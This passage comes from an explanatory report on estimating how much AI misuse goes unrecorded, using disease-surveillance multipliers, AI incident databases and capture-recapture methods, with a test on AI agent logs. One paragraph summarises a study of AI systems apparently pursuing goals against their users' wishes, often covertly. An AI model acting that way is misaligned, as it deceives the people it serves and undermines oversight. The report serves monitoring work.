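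Better surveys can also create a false trend. A 1999 estimate used care-seeking rates of 15% and 12% instead of 35% and 18%, which led to larger multipliers. Scallan and colleagues therefore warn against comparing their totals with the older ones to judge whether food has become safer. They recommend FoodNet's own figures for tracking trends, since these come from a consistent method. Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025) have since published new estimates for 2019.

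### Six filters between an AI incident and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe a similar chain for public AI incident databases. This table uses invented pass rates to show how 500 listed incidents could come from almost 42,000 real ones.

| Filter | What has to happen | Share that passes | Incidents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Start) | | | 41,667 |
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | 0.5 | 20,833 |
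| Attribution | Someone recognises that AI was involved | 0.4 | 8,333 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | 0.6 | 5,000 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 0.2 | 1,000 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 0.5 | 500 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 1.0 | 500 |

The analyst sees only the 500 and divides by the product of the pass rates, 0.012, which is the same as multiplying by about 83. The scope filter passes everything here because the analyst has chosen to count only events that fit the database's definition.

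Suppose each of the other five rates is off by a factor of 1.5. If all five are too low, the true total is 41,667 ÷ 1.5⁵, or about 5,500. If all five are too high, it is about 316,000. Each error alone looks minor, like mistaking 40% for 60%, but together they make the highest total 58 times the lowest.

The range is narrower if the errors are independent. Mengesha and colleagues express uncertainty as a factor: a factor of 1.5 means the true value has a 95% chance of lying between the estimate divided by 1.5 and the estimate multiplied by 1.5. Five independent factors of 1.5 combine to about 2.5, which gives a range of roughly 17,000 to 103,000. But an analyst who bases all the pass rates on famous incidents will probably set them all too high, because famous incidents are the ones that got through every filter.

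A single multiplier also hides differences in how likely incidents are to be listed. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to include a high share of sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers, such as a chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral. They expect a low share of slow and diffuse harms, such as a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English isn't spoken. Suppose that dramatic incidents have a 10% chance of being listed and diffuse ones have a 0.1% chance, and that 450 of the 500 listed incidents are dramatic and 50 are diffuse. The true total is then 4,500 + 50,000 = 54,500. An analyst who applied the 10% chance to all 500 would estimate 5,000.

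Differences this large occur in disease surveillance. For salmonellosis in Australia, one study that Gibbons and colleagues reviewed gives a multiplier of 1.8 for bloody diarrhoea lasting five days or more and 143 for milder diarrhoea lasting a day or two.

### What the databases contain

The AI Incident Database (AIID) listed 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues wrote. Volunteers submit most of its material, usually after reading a news article, and editors decide what counts as one incident. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, so which incidents get recorded depends heavily on what a small group of people reads.

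The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the larger AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which lists 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. AIM uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. Articles about the same event published more than four days apart may become separate entries, and some entries describe general patterns instead of a specific event. Mengesha and colleagues repeated their search for self-harm cases in AIM and found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three incidents remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

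An analyst therefore has to clean the list before scaling it up. With a multiplier of 83, those 77 entries would become about 6,400 cases, while the three incidents would become about 250. Matching entries across databases raises further problems, which belong in the discussion of the overlapping-lists method.

The disclosure filter may be especially hard to improve. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains that a company's written account of harm can become evidence against it in court. The companies that best understand a failure therefore have a reason not to document it. McGregor founded the AIID and co-wrote both 2026 monitoring papers discussed here, so this view is informed but not independent. EU and Californian laws require companies to report only the most serious incidents to the authorities.

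How incidents come to light also affects how much risk a list of them seems to show. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public records of incidents involving AI agents, 38% of which involved real harm. Real harm occurred in only five of the 285 records that were researchers' demonstrations or vulnerability disclosures, compared with 179 of the other 202. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share with real harm would fall even if agents caused just as much harm as before.

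### A public-health model of AI incidents

Abraham and colleagues tried to remove the effects of growing use, reporting delay and media attention, so that any remaining change would reflect the risk itself. Unlike multipliers, their method does not estimate how many incidents the AIID misses. They applied their model to self-driving cars and deepfakes, for which the available data differ greatly.

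| | Self-driving cars | Deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the AIID | 75 (July 2014 to February 2025) | 296 (March 2017 to September 2025) |
| Measure of exposure | Autonomous miles driven in California | Stars on eight GitHub projects |
| Average reporting delay | 170 days | 17 days since 2021 |
| Correction for media attention | None | Google searches for "deepfake" |
| Outside check | Mandatory collision reports | None |

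Recent months look safer than they were because some incidents reach the database late. Abraham and colleagues corrected for this by "nowcasting", which uses past delays to estimate how many incidents have yet to be added. If only a fifth of a month's incidents usually reach the database by the end of that month, the analyst multiplies the latest count by five. This correction doesn't account for incidents that never reach the database.

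For cars, the mileage data cover 23.4 million miles from December 2020 to November 2024. The AIID has 39 incidents from that period, or 1.67 per million miles. Incident counts were flat while the rate per mile fell, which suggests to Abraham and colleagues that the number of incidents reflects more driving rather than greater danger. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are compatible with no change. The incidents come from several states, but the miles come only from California. Industry figures cited by Mengesha and colleagues imply about 100 million autonomous miles nationwide between mid-2023 and May 2025 alone.

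Delay can't be the main reason the AIID matches the mandatory collision reports so poorly. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, and shifting one by two months to allow for slow reporting raised it only to 0.20, which was still not significant.

Abraham and colleagues did not correct for media attention in the case of cars, because they judged that bursts of coverage were too short to matter. One of their own examples casts doubt on this. The robotaxi company Cruise stopped operating in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but incidents in the AIID rose in the following months because the press was covering the story.

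Exposure is much harder to measure for deepfakes, since nobody counts how many deepfakes people make. Abraham and colleagues estimated it from the stars that users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, gave to eight deepfake tools. They halved the weight of each star every 24 months to allow for tools going out of use. The adjusted level of incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, although the raw count did not surge until 2023.

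This result held when Abraham and colleagues tried half-lives of 6 and 12 months and varied other settings. These tests don't establish whether GitHub stars track the number of deepfakes. They may not, because someone who uses a commercial app or website needs no GitHub project. The interpretation of the result also depends on how phases are classified. The period since March 2022 is "Endemic Mitigated" under the model's six-phase scheme but "Endemic Unmitigated" under a simpler one.

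Using searches to correct for attention can also remove part of a real increase. People may search for "deepfake" because the press is covering the subject, but also because deepfakes have become more common.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) also compared incidents with attention in *Scheming in the wild*, but used posts on X instead of the news. They looked for conversations in which an AI system appeared to pursue goals against its user's wishes, often covertly. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026, while posts discussing the subject rose 1.7-fold, so greater interest probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Wider use of AI agents, which the comparison does not account for, might explain much of the rest.

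### Where AI multipliers could come from

Mandatory registers are a good source, but most kinds of AI misuse have none. The Californian file that Abraham and colleagues used contains 793 collisions. Even if all 75 of the AIID's self-driving incidents were among them, the AIID would include only 9% of the collisions, so the multiplier would be at least 10.

Surveys can find victims who never complained. Mengesha and colleagues cite research for the US Federal Trade Commission which found that about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private consumer organisation. That implies about 20 victims for every complaint. In 2025, the FBI's complaint centre received about 62,000 complaints about a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated images and voices. Multiplying by 20 gives about 1.24 million victims.

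The figure of 20 relies on surveys from 2005 to 2017, before scammers had today's AI tools. It may be too low, because the 4.8% covers complaints to any of these bodies and the FBI receives only some of them. But it may also be too high, because the average reported loss was about $117,000, and people who lose that much probably complain more often than the typical fraud victim.

The attribution filter matters even more. Only about 4,400 investment fraud complaints mentioned AI, and multiplying these by 20 gives 88,000 victims instead of 1.24 million. A survey may not show which figure is closer to the truth, because many victims can't tell whether a scammer used AI. Some misuse also has no victim to ask, such as a failed attempt to get instructions for a weapon.

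An audit can measure the later filters. Suppose an AI company lets an auditor draw 200 confirmed misuse cases at random from its files, and the auditor finds three of them in a public database. The pass rate is 1.5%, so the multiplier is 67. But with only three matches, the 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from about 23 to 320. The audit also doesn't cover cases that the company never detected.

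Test requests can expose faults in a company's logging. Seeded test cases like these work less well outside a company, because seeding a public database would mean planting false stories in the news.

Sometimes a provider's own data make a multiplier unnecessary. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots had 2.4 million harmful conversations about self-harm in the US in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. They combined user numbers and OpenAI's test results with its statement that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The total number of relevant conversations grew faster, from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about a third. The estimates are rough because they assume that other companies' chatbots and users resemble OpenAI's, but they are based on measured use, which lists of news stories don't provide.

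### Why a multiplier may not transfer

A multiplier measured for one disease can be badly wrong for another, even a closely related one. Scallan and colleagues used the same surveillance system for two species of *Vibrio* bacteria, but their underdiagnosis multiplier was 1.7 for one species and 142 for the other. The species with the lower multiplier usually causes severe illness, and the researchers assumed that 90% of its victims seek care. *Infectious Disease Underreporting Is Predicted by Country-Level Preparedness, Politics, and Pathogen Severity*, a comparison of 32 pathogens in 52 countries, similarly found that deadlier diseases were more likely to be reported. It also found that reporting was more complete in countries better prepared for epidemics.

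A multiplier can also go out of date. *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario* covers only the spring of 2020 but gives separate estimates for three periods, because the rules on who could get a test kept changing. *Amazon Bedrock*'s retention rules also changed three times in 2026, so a multiplier from March could have been wrong by December. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. They conclude that records of past losses will go out of date quickly, and the same probably applies to multipliers.

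The objection is weaker for trends. If a database includes 1% of incidents in both years, a doubling of the count means that incidents doubled, even if nobody knows the share. *Reporting errors in infectious disease outbreaks* similarly finds that estimates for epidemics may change little when the share of cases reported is stable, but substantially when it varies. For AI misuse, a new classifier, retention rule or reporting law can change that share suddenly.

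Gibbons and colleagues accept borrowing a multiplier under certain conditions but do not favour it. Scallan and colleagues had to borrow one for *Clostridium perfringens*, a bacterium for which they had data only from outbreaks. They multiplied 1,295 confirmed cases by 25.5 to account for illnesses outside reported outbreaks, and then by 29.3, the multiplier borrowed from *Salmonella*. The result was 966,000 illnesses, with a range from 192,000 to 2.5 million. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, compared with 2.6 times for *Salmonella*. Even this wide range depends on the assumption that people with the two infections are equally likely to get a diagnosis.

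A provider that applies A's detection rate to B makes the same kind of assumption, and should also report a wide range. Multiplying can't give a useful estimate for C, because its recorded count is zero.

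## Estimating missed cases from overlapping lists

A multiplier requires outside evidence of how many cases go unreported. When two lists cover the same kind of misuse, their overlap can provide that evidence. If most accounts on one list are also on the other, the two lists together probably include nearly all the accounts involved, but if the overlap is small, many accounts are probably missing from both.

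This method is called capture-recapture because ecologists use it to count animals. They mark the fish they catch, release them, and see what share of a later catch has marks. Researchers use a similar method to count hidden groups of people. As *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* explains, they may hand out brightly coloured bracelets in one survey and ask people in a second survey whether they received one.

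### From the overlap to a total

Suppose a provider wants to know how many accounts used its model for fraud in March. Its classifier finds 400 such accounts and user reports find 250, with 100 accounts on both lists. The provider therefore knows of 400 + 250 − 100 = 550 accounts, but it doesn't know how many are on neither list.

The user reports can be used to test the classifier. The classifier found 100 of the 250 reported accounts, or 40%. If it finds reported and unreported accounts equally well, the 400 accounts it found are 40% of the total. The total is then 400 ÷ 0.40 = 1,000, which leaves 450 accounts on neither list.

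In symbols, let N be the total, p the chance that an abusive account is on the classifier's list, and q the chance that a user reports it. The lists then have about Np and Nq accounts. If they are independent, about Npq accounts are on both, and multiplying the two list sizes and dividing by the overlap gives N:

(Np × Nq) ÷ Npq = N

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. For the fraud accounts, it is 400 × 250 ÷ 100 = 1,000.

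The estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small, and it has no value when the overlap is zero. Chapman's correction, published in 1951, adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

(401 × 251) ÷ 101 − 1 ≈ 996

Chapman's correction hardly matters here, but if lists of 20 and 12 accounts had two in common, it would lower the estimate from 120 to 90. It can also overcorrect. When Doerfler, Mao and colleagues simulated a population with 50 real cases and an overlap of about two, Chapman's estimate averaged 46 (*Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, 2025).

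The usual variance formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 866 to 1,125 for the number of fraud accounts. This covers only chance variation in which accounts end up on each list. If the method's assumptions are wrong, the error can be much larger.

### What has to be true of the lists

The method assumes that the set of abusive accounts stays the same while the provider compiles both lists, but bans can change it. Suppose there are 1,000 abusive accounts. The provider's classifier finds 400 of them, and the provider bans 200 of those before any user can report them. If users report a quarter of the remaining 800, they report 200 accounts, of which 50 are on the classifier's list. The estimate is then 400 × 200 ÷ 50 = 1,600. The provider could avoid this error by delaying bans until the end of the month, but the accounts would defraud more people in the meantime.

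The analyst also has to recognise when the same account is on both lists. A fraud victim may send only a screenshot, and some API customers don't pass on identifiers for their users. Missing 20 of the 100 matches raises the estimate to 1,250, while wrongly matching 20 pairs of different accounts lowers it to 833.

Matching is especially difficult with public incident databases, because the OECD's monitor may split one event into several entries. Suppose the AI Incident Database lists 100 incidents and the OECD's monitor covers 60, with 30 in both. The estimated total is 200. If those 60 incidents appear as 90 entries and the analyst matches only one entry per incident, the estimate rises to 300.

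False cases on a list also raise the estimate. If 100 of the classifier's 400 accounts are innocent and no user has reported them, the correct estimate is 300 × 250 ÷ 100 = 750. The provider can have people confirm every account on both lists before comparing the lists. When that is impossible, *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) describes a way to estimate a total from a list that contains errors.

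The basic method also assumes that every abusive account has the same chance of appearing on a given list. This assumption is unlikely to hold for AI misuse, because careful scammers are harder for both classifiers and users to spot. The table shows an invented case with equal numbers of careless and careful scammers.

| | Abusive accounts | Found by classifier | Reported by users | On both lists |
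|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 500 | 300 | 200 | 120 |
| Careful | 500 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 250 | 130 |

An analyst who sees only the bottom row estimates 400 × 250 ÷ 130, or 769 accounts. Calculating each group separately gives 500 and 500, which add up to the correct total of 1,000. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) develops this idea, requiring two lists to be independent only among cases with the same recorded characteristics. A provider could group accounts by product or country, but it has no record of how careful a scammer is.

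Only one of the lists needs to give every account an equal chance of inclusion, as long as being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. If the classifier found 40% of careless scammers and 40% of careful ones, the estimate would be correct however unevenly users reported the two groups.

### When the lists depend on each other

The remaining assumption is that the lists are independent. Statisticians often measure dependence with an odds ratio. Among the accounts the classifier found, the odds that a user reported them are 100 to 300. Among those it did not find, the odds are 150 to the unknown number on neither list. Dividing the first odds by the second gives the odds ratio, which is 1 if the lists are independent. Rearranging gives:

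accounts on neither list = odds ratio × (300 × 150 ÷ 100) = odds ratio × 450

| Odds ratio between the lists | Accounts on neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 225 | 775 |
| 1 | 450 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 1,900 |
| 10 | 4,500 | 5,050 |

The provider's two lists look the same in every row. If the odds ratio is really 3, an analyst who assumes the lists are independent misses almost half of the accounts.

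Dependence is often positive because the same conditions put a case on both lists. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review, gives an example from hospitals. The doctors who enter a diagnosis in the hospital database often also notify the other registers, so a case they miss there is likely to be missing from the registers too.

A logging switch can have the same effect at an AI company. Suppose there are 1,000 abusive accounts and logging is on for 500 of them. The classifier's results are stored only for these 500, and staff need the stored conversation to confirm a user report. If the classifier finds 80% of the logged accounts and users report 50% of them, the lists contain 400 and 250 accounts, with 200 on both. The estimate is 400 × 250 ÷ 200 = 500, which is the number of logged accounts. It leaves out the other 500 because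 they could not appear on either list.

Adding more lists from the same logs would not help. For the same reason, comparing the two public incident databases cannot reveal incidents that never made the news.

A list from outside the company can help if it covers logged and unlogged accounts equally well. Suppose fraud victims' complaints identify a quarter of the 1,000 abusive accounts, whether or not the accounts are logged. That gives 250 accounts, 125 of them logged, and the classifier would have found 100 of those 125. The estimate is then 400 × 250 ÷ 100 = 1,000, which is correct. The provider would still need some record, such as billing data, to connect each complaint to an account.

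Lists also become dependent when people pass cases from one to the other. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) compares this to catching fish in a net, setting some aside, and counting them in the next catch. The paper calls such cases "precaptured" because they did not reach the second list independently.

At an AI company, the staff who receive a user report might ask the classifier team to investigate the account. If they pass on 60 of the 150 reported accounts that the classifier missed, the classifier's list grows from 400 to 460 and the overlap from 100 to 160. The estimate falls from 1,000 to 719, although the amount of misuse hasn't changed. Jones and colleagues recommend recording where each referral came from and when each case entered each list, so that analysts can remove cases that one list passed to another.

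### Adding a third list

A third list gives the analyst some information about dependence between the lists. The review of French databases strongly recommends using at least three lists, although it found only one study that did so.

Three lists divide accounts into eight groups, according to which of the lists, if any, each account is on. The analyst can count seven of these groups, but not the accounts that are on no list. A log-linear model describes the logarithm of each group's expected size as a sum of terms. The full model has eight terms: a constant, one for each list, one for each pair of lists, and one for all three together. Seven counts cannot determine eight terms, so the analyst has to set at least one term to zero.

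Analysts conventionally drop the three-way interaction term, which assumes that the odds ratio between any two lists is the same for cases on the third list and cases not on it. With two lists, the model has four terms but only three observed counts, so analysts drop the pairwise interaction term. This assumes that the lists are independent and gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate.

Jones and colleagues show how much the choice of model can matter. They used records of 192,551 people in England who used opiates or crack cocaine in 2009–10 and appeared on at least one of three lists: drug treatment, arrest for possession, and probation. Four models, each with seven terms, perfectly fit the number of people in each of the seven possible combinations of lists.

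| Assumption | Estimated number of users |
|---|---|
| Treatment and probation are independent among people not arrested | 288,000 |
| Arrest and probation are independent among people not in treatment | 373,200 |
| Treatment and arrest are independent among people not on probation | 404,000 |
| There is no three-way interaction (the convention) | 927,000 |

The conventional model implies that 2.7% of adults aged 15 to 64 used these drugs. Its estimate is more than three times the published one, and experts considered it infeasible. With a fourth list added, of people in prison, the best-fitting conventional model gave an even less plausible estimate of about 1.6 million.

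Referrals are a likely reason, because police and probation services send people to treatment. Jones and colleagues tested this with simulated data in which the true total was 200,000. In one simulation, the conventional model gave an estimate of 306,500, and none of the four perfectly fitting models had a 95% interval that included the true total. A model that described the referrals correctly gave an estimate of 199,800. But the researchers knew which model to use only because they had created the data.

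### The assumption behind every total

*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that this problem is general. The lists show how the observed cases are distributed among the groups, but not what share of all cases is missing from every list. To estimate that share, an analyst has to assume how the observed and unobserved cases are related. Two models can fit the observed counts equally well but give totals that differ by any amount.

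In the fraud example, the observed groups contain 300, 150 and 100 accounts. These counts are compatible with 0, 450 or 10,000 missed accounts, depending on the odds ratio. More data would make the proportions among observed accounts more precise but would not show which odds ratio is right.

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues illustrate this with four lists of civilians killed in the Kosovo war in 1999, which together include 4,400 people. Through interviews, the American Bar Association identified 1,528 of them and Human Rights Watch identified 685, with 108 on both lists. If these two lists are independent, the total is 1,528 × 685 ÷ 108, or about 9,700, with a 95% interval of roughly 8,100 to 11,300. The conventional assumption for all four lists gives about 16,900, with an interval of 5,300 to 28,600.

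Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the smaller figure because they can give reasons for its assumption. The two organisations interviewed refugees in similar areas and made no obvious effort to include or exclude each other's witnesses. The conventional assumption for four lists concerns ratios of odds ratios, which are hard to connect to anything the interviewers did. But even the smaller figure is sensitive to its assumption. It would rise to about 12,900 if the odds of being on the ABA's list were about 1.4 times as high for people on the Human Rights Watch list as for others.

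Analysts often try to avoid this judgment by choosing the model with the best Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra terms. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *On some pitfalls of the log-linear modeling framework for capture-recapture studies*, tested this practice on 1,000 simulated datasets with a true total of 5,000. Among the eight conventional models for three lists, the same model had the best AIC in 996 datasets, and its estimates averaged 8,053. When they allowed all 127 possible models, the estimates from the model that most often had the best AIC averaged 3,040.

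More elaborate models can relax some assumptions. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) lets the chance of appearing on a list vary with a case's recorded characteristics. It restricts the dependence among some of the lists only for cases absent from the others, but it still needs that restriction, which the observed cases can't confirm.

### Reporting a range

An analyst who cannot justify a single odds ratio may be able to justify a range. If the provider is confident that the odds ratio between its classifier and user reports is between 1 and 3, the total is between 1,000 and 1,900, before allowing for chance. If bans might also have made the dependence negative, an odds ratio between 0.5 and 3 gives a total between 775 and 1,900.

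In *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020) turn such limits into confidence intervals. They studied people who inject drugs in Brussels, using lists from a fieldwork study, drug treatment centres and a crisis centre. The lists contained 306 different people. They expected positive dependence between each pair of lists, partly because the fieldwork study had recruited its first participants through treatment centres and needle exchanges.

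| Assumed odds ratio for each pair | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 425 to 617 |
| 1 to 5 | 454 to 754 |
| 1 to 10 | 454 to 1,284 |

The narrowest interval is the least credible because it rests on conflicting limits. If the odds ratio is at least 1, the overlap between the fieldwork study and the treatment centres implies at least 553 people. If the odds ratio is at most 3, the overlap between the fieldwork study and the crisis centre implies at most 409. Both assumptions can hold only if chance has distorted the counts. In their simulations, Sun and colleagues treat any upper limit on the odds ratio below about 5.1 as inconsistent with such counts, so an analyst should check for conflicts before trusting a narrow interval.

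The third list, from the treatment centres, gave a minimum for the dependence between the other two. It included 103 clients who were on neither of them. If these were the only people missed by both the fieldwork study and the crisis centre, the odds ratio between those two lists would be 1.5, and any further missed people would raise it. But the data do not give a maximum odds ratio, which an analyst needs to set an upper limit on the total.

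An AI provider could roughly estimate the maximum from a deployment that keeps full logs. If people read a random sample of accounts there, the provider could estimate how many are on neither list and calculate the odds ratio. Applying that ratio to other deployments would still require judgment, as with a borrowed detection rate. Sun and colleagues advise researchers to report results for several limits and explain which they prefer.

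### Making one list a random sample

A provider that can create one of the lists by random sampling does not have to guess about dependence. Every abusive account then has the same chance of being in the sample, whether or not it is on another list. Robert Lyles of Emory University and colleagues call this list an "anchor stream". *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) calls this design the only "sure-fire way" to guarantee independence in practice.

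Suppose the provider in the fraud example has 100,000 accounts. It combines its two lists into one with 550 confirmed cases, then draws a random 10% of all accounts for people to read. They find 100 abusive accounts, of which 55 are already on the combined list and 45 are new. Each new case represents ten accounts:

total = listed cases + new cases ÷ sampling rate = 550 + 45 ÷ 0.10 = 1,000

The 95% margin of error is about ±125, compared with ±185 for the random sample alone. It is smaller because the provider already knows about the 550 listed accounts and needs the sample only to estimate the rest. This resembles the earlier calculation for configuration A, which sampled flagged and unflagged conversations separately.

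The sample would also reveal dependence between the original lists. If the lists had an odds ratio of 3 and the true total were 1,900, readers would find about 135 new cases instead of the 45 expected if the lists were independent.

Doerfler and colleagues applied the design to 1,029 breast cancer patients in the Atlanta area. Hospital reports, after checking, supplied 64 recurrences. Staff then reviewed the records of 200 randomly chosen patients and found 31 recurrences, 19 of them not on the hospitals' list. They estimated a total of 161.5 recurrences, with a 95% interval of 130 to 204. The random sample alone gave almost the same total but a wider interval, 113 to 206. Chapman's estimate had the widest interval, 120 to 263.

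*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the sample after the other list has closed, because testing people earlier could change whether they come forward on their own. Similarly, if an AI company banned the abusive accounts in its sample halfway through the month, users could no longer report them.

Labelling errors also affect the estimate. If readers judged one in 1,000 innocent accounts to be abusive, the estimated total would rise by about 100.

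The design works for configuration A and would work for B if the provider also kept a random sample of unflagged conversations. For C, an analyst would have to rely on outside lists and assumptions about how those lists depend on each other.

### Whether to use the method at all

Epidemiologists disagree about how far to trust capture-recapture, but officials use it widely. Jones and colleagues note that it is the recommended method in Europe for estimating how many people are problem drug users, and that the United Kingdom has used it to monitor the effects of drug policy. In 2018, researchers used three rounds of capture in seven Nigerian states to plan HIV services for sex workers, men who have sex with men, and people who inject drugs. Ordinary surveys often miss people in these groups because they have good reason to hide.

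*Key Population Size Estimation to Guide HIV Epidemic Responses in Nigeria* argues that a third source strengthens the method by relaxing the assumption of independence. That is true, but researchers then have to assume instead that there is no highest-order dependence, as *A three-source capture-recapture estimate of the number of new HIV diagnoses*, a study of children in France, acknowledges. The statistician Richard Cormack called this assumption an "act of faith".

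Some critics want to limit how the method is used. Sun and colleagues cite a study of cancer registries that concluded the method may not be useful for routine checks of completeness, partly because it handles dependence badly. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues argue that researchers should not publish an estimate when they cannot justify an assumption for their particular lists. Zhang and colleagues want epidemiologists to stop treating log-linear models as the standard approach and to start from what they know about how each list works.

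Despite their results for England, Jones and colleagues do not reject capture-recapture. They advise researchers to choose lists without complicated links between them, and to use outside evidence about referrals when that isn't possible. The critics' case is therefore strongest against feeding whatever lists exist into standard software and reporting the best-fitting model.

Supporters can also reply that a count of known cases is usually a worse estimate of the total. If the true number of fraud accounts is 1,900, an estimate of 1,000 is closer than the 550 on the lists. When an analyst has good reason to expect positive dependence, and the other assumptions hold, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate can serve as a rough minimum. With AI misuse, fast bans can make the estimate too high instead, so the analyst has to justify the expected direction of the error for each pair of lists.

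The disagreement is hard to settle using data on drug users or war deaths, because researchers rarely learn the true total. AI systems are easier to test under controlled conditions, and in 2026 researchers tried the overlapping-lists method on AI agent logs.

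## A test of overlapping lists on AI agent logs

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the overlapping-lists method on AI agents in five studies where a separate ledger gave the true number of actions. An action is any use of a tool that changes the agent's environment or sends data out, such as correcting an order or emailing a customer. The studies counted actions of all kinds, not misuse specifically, so they show whether the method can account for missing records but not how well a check detects misuse.

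Theodoro set the method and pass mark for each study before that study's runs. The main measure was coverage, the share of runs or simulations in which the 95% confidence interval contains the true number. A sound interval should have coverage of about 95%, and the pass mark was 90%.

### Earlier tests on software

Researchers introduced capture-recapture for software inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Several inspectors search the same document for defects, and each inspector's findings form one list. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested this on requirements documents with a known number of defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough, and the estimates could be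 far too low, probably because inspectors tend to find the same easy defects and miss the same hard ones.

In an older version of the method, engineers planted artificial defects and counted how many the testers found. Briand and colleagues cite the objection that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. A provider's test requests can likewise be easier to find than real misuse.

Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, suggested using the method to estimate how many undiscovered security flaws a program has, for example by having at least three teams attack it independently. Geer knew of nobody who had tried this. Theodoro cites two recent projects that use language models. One estimates how complete a model's security audit is, and the other uses several models as judges to count labelling errors. The second project's intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a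 plain count.

### Two minutes of traffic and one outage

In Theodoro's first four studies, a program deleted records from complete logs. The fifth let real logging software lose them. Two programs replayed recorded agent sessions and sent the tool calls to one service, which kept the ledger. The programs shared no numbering, so nobody could find the total by reading the last number. Three incomplete records, which Theodoro calls witnesses, were available for the estimate:

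- the sender's traces, in which each program noted the calls it made;
- the receiver's access log, which noted the calls that arrived;
- the final state of the environment, including any messages sent out.

The first two are telemetry, and each reached storage through its own relay. In the main test, a script killed both relays together and restarted them 15 to 45 seconds later. The final state did not depend on the relays, but it did not show actions that later ones had overwritten or undone.

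A run lasted about two minutes and contained 316 to 353 actions. On average, the traces missed 19% of them, the access log 30% and the final state about 40%. About 7% of the actions, or 23 per run, were missing from all three.

Because the two telemetry logs fail together, the estimator merges them into one list and compares it with the final state:

actions missing from every log = (only in final state × only in telemetry) ÷ in both

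This is the usual two-list estimate, restricted to the missing cases. Across the 277 usable runs, 9,223 actions were only in the final state, 30,323 were only in telemetry and 46,294 were in both. The formula gives 9,223 × 30,323 ÷ 46,294, or about 6,040 actions missing from both. The ledger shows 6,252, so the pooled estimate is about 3% too low.

Theodoro made a separate estimate for each run and compared it with simpler methods:

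| Method | Runs whose interval held the true count (of 277) | Median error, in actions |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry and final state, widened interval | 269 | 3.9 |
| Telemetry and final state, standard interval | 250 | 4.0 |
| Gaps in request numbers | 34 | 14.3 |
| All distinct actions in any log | 2 | 22.0 |
| The two telemetry logs alone | 10 | 50.7 |

An outage removes many records at once, so Theodoro made the main method's interval wider than a standard one, based on how much the mix of records varied between sessions. This raised coverage from 90% to 97% and increased the typical interval's width from 24 actions to 32.

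The estimate based on the overlap between the two telemetry logs was less accurate than a simple count of everything on file. The logs had lost mostly the same actions, so their surviving records were almost identical, which made the logs look nearly complete. On average, 56 actions per run were missing from both logs, and the estimate added back fewer than two.

Theodoro had planned 300 runs of this test but excluded 23 that broke rules set in advance, for example because a call went out late. If all 23 count as failures, the interval contained the true count in 269 of 300 runs, or 90%, and the study no longer shows that the method meets its pass mark. Counting them all as failures is probably too harsh, because most of them took place when the laptop running the test had gone to sleep or was on battery power. Twenty of the excluded runs still left full records, and the interval contained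 the true count in 19 of those. Counting those 19 as successes would bring the total to 288 of 300, though Theodoro calculated this only after seeing the results.

### When counting gaps works better

Request numbers offer a simpler way to find missing records. If the surviving records of a session are numbered 1, 2, 5 and 6, records 3 and 4 are missing. But the numbers don't show how many requests came after number 6, so the analyst has to estimate how many records an outage removed from the end of the session.

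In the live test, the overlapping lists gave a closer estimate than the gaps in 223 of 277 runs. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the gap method did not use the final state. Theodoro later compared the overlapping lists with the larger of two numbers, the gap count and the number of distinct actions in any log. The overlapping lists were still closer in 219 runs.

A good counter can be a better choice than overlapping lists. In simulations where one gateway numbered every action and records went missing one by one, both methods passed, and the counter's interval was a third narrower. When 5% of actions bypassed the gateway, the coverage of the counter's interval fell to 0.2%, compared with 93% for the overlapping lists.

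### Four failures that give no warning

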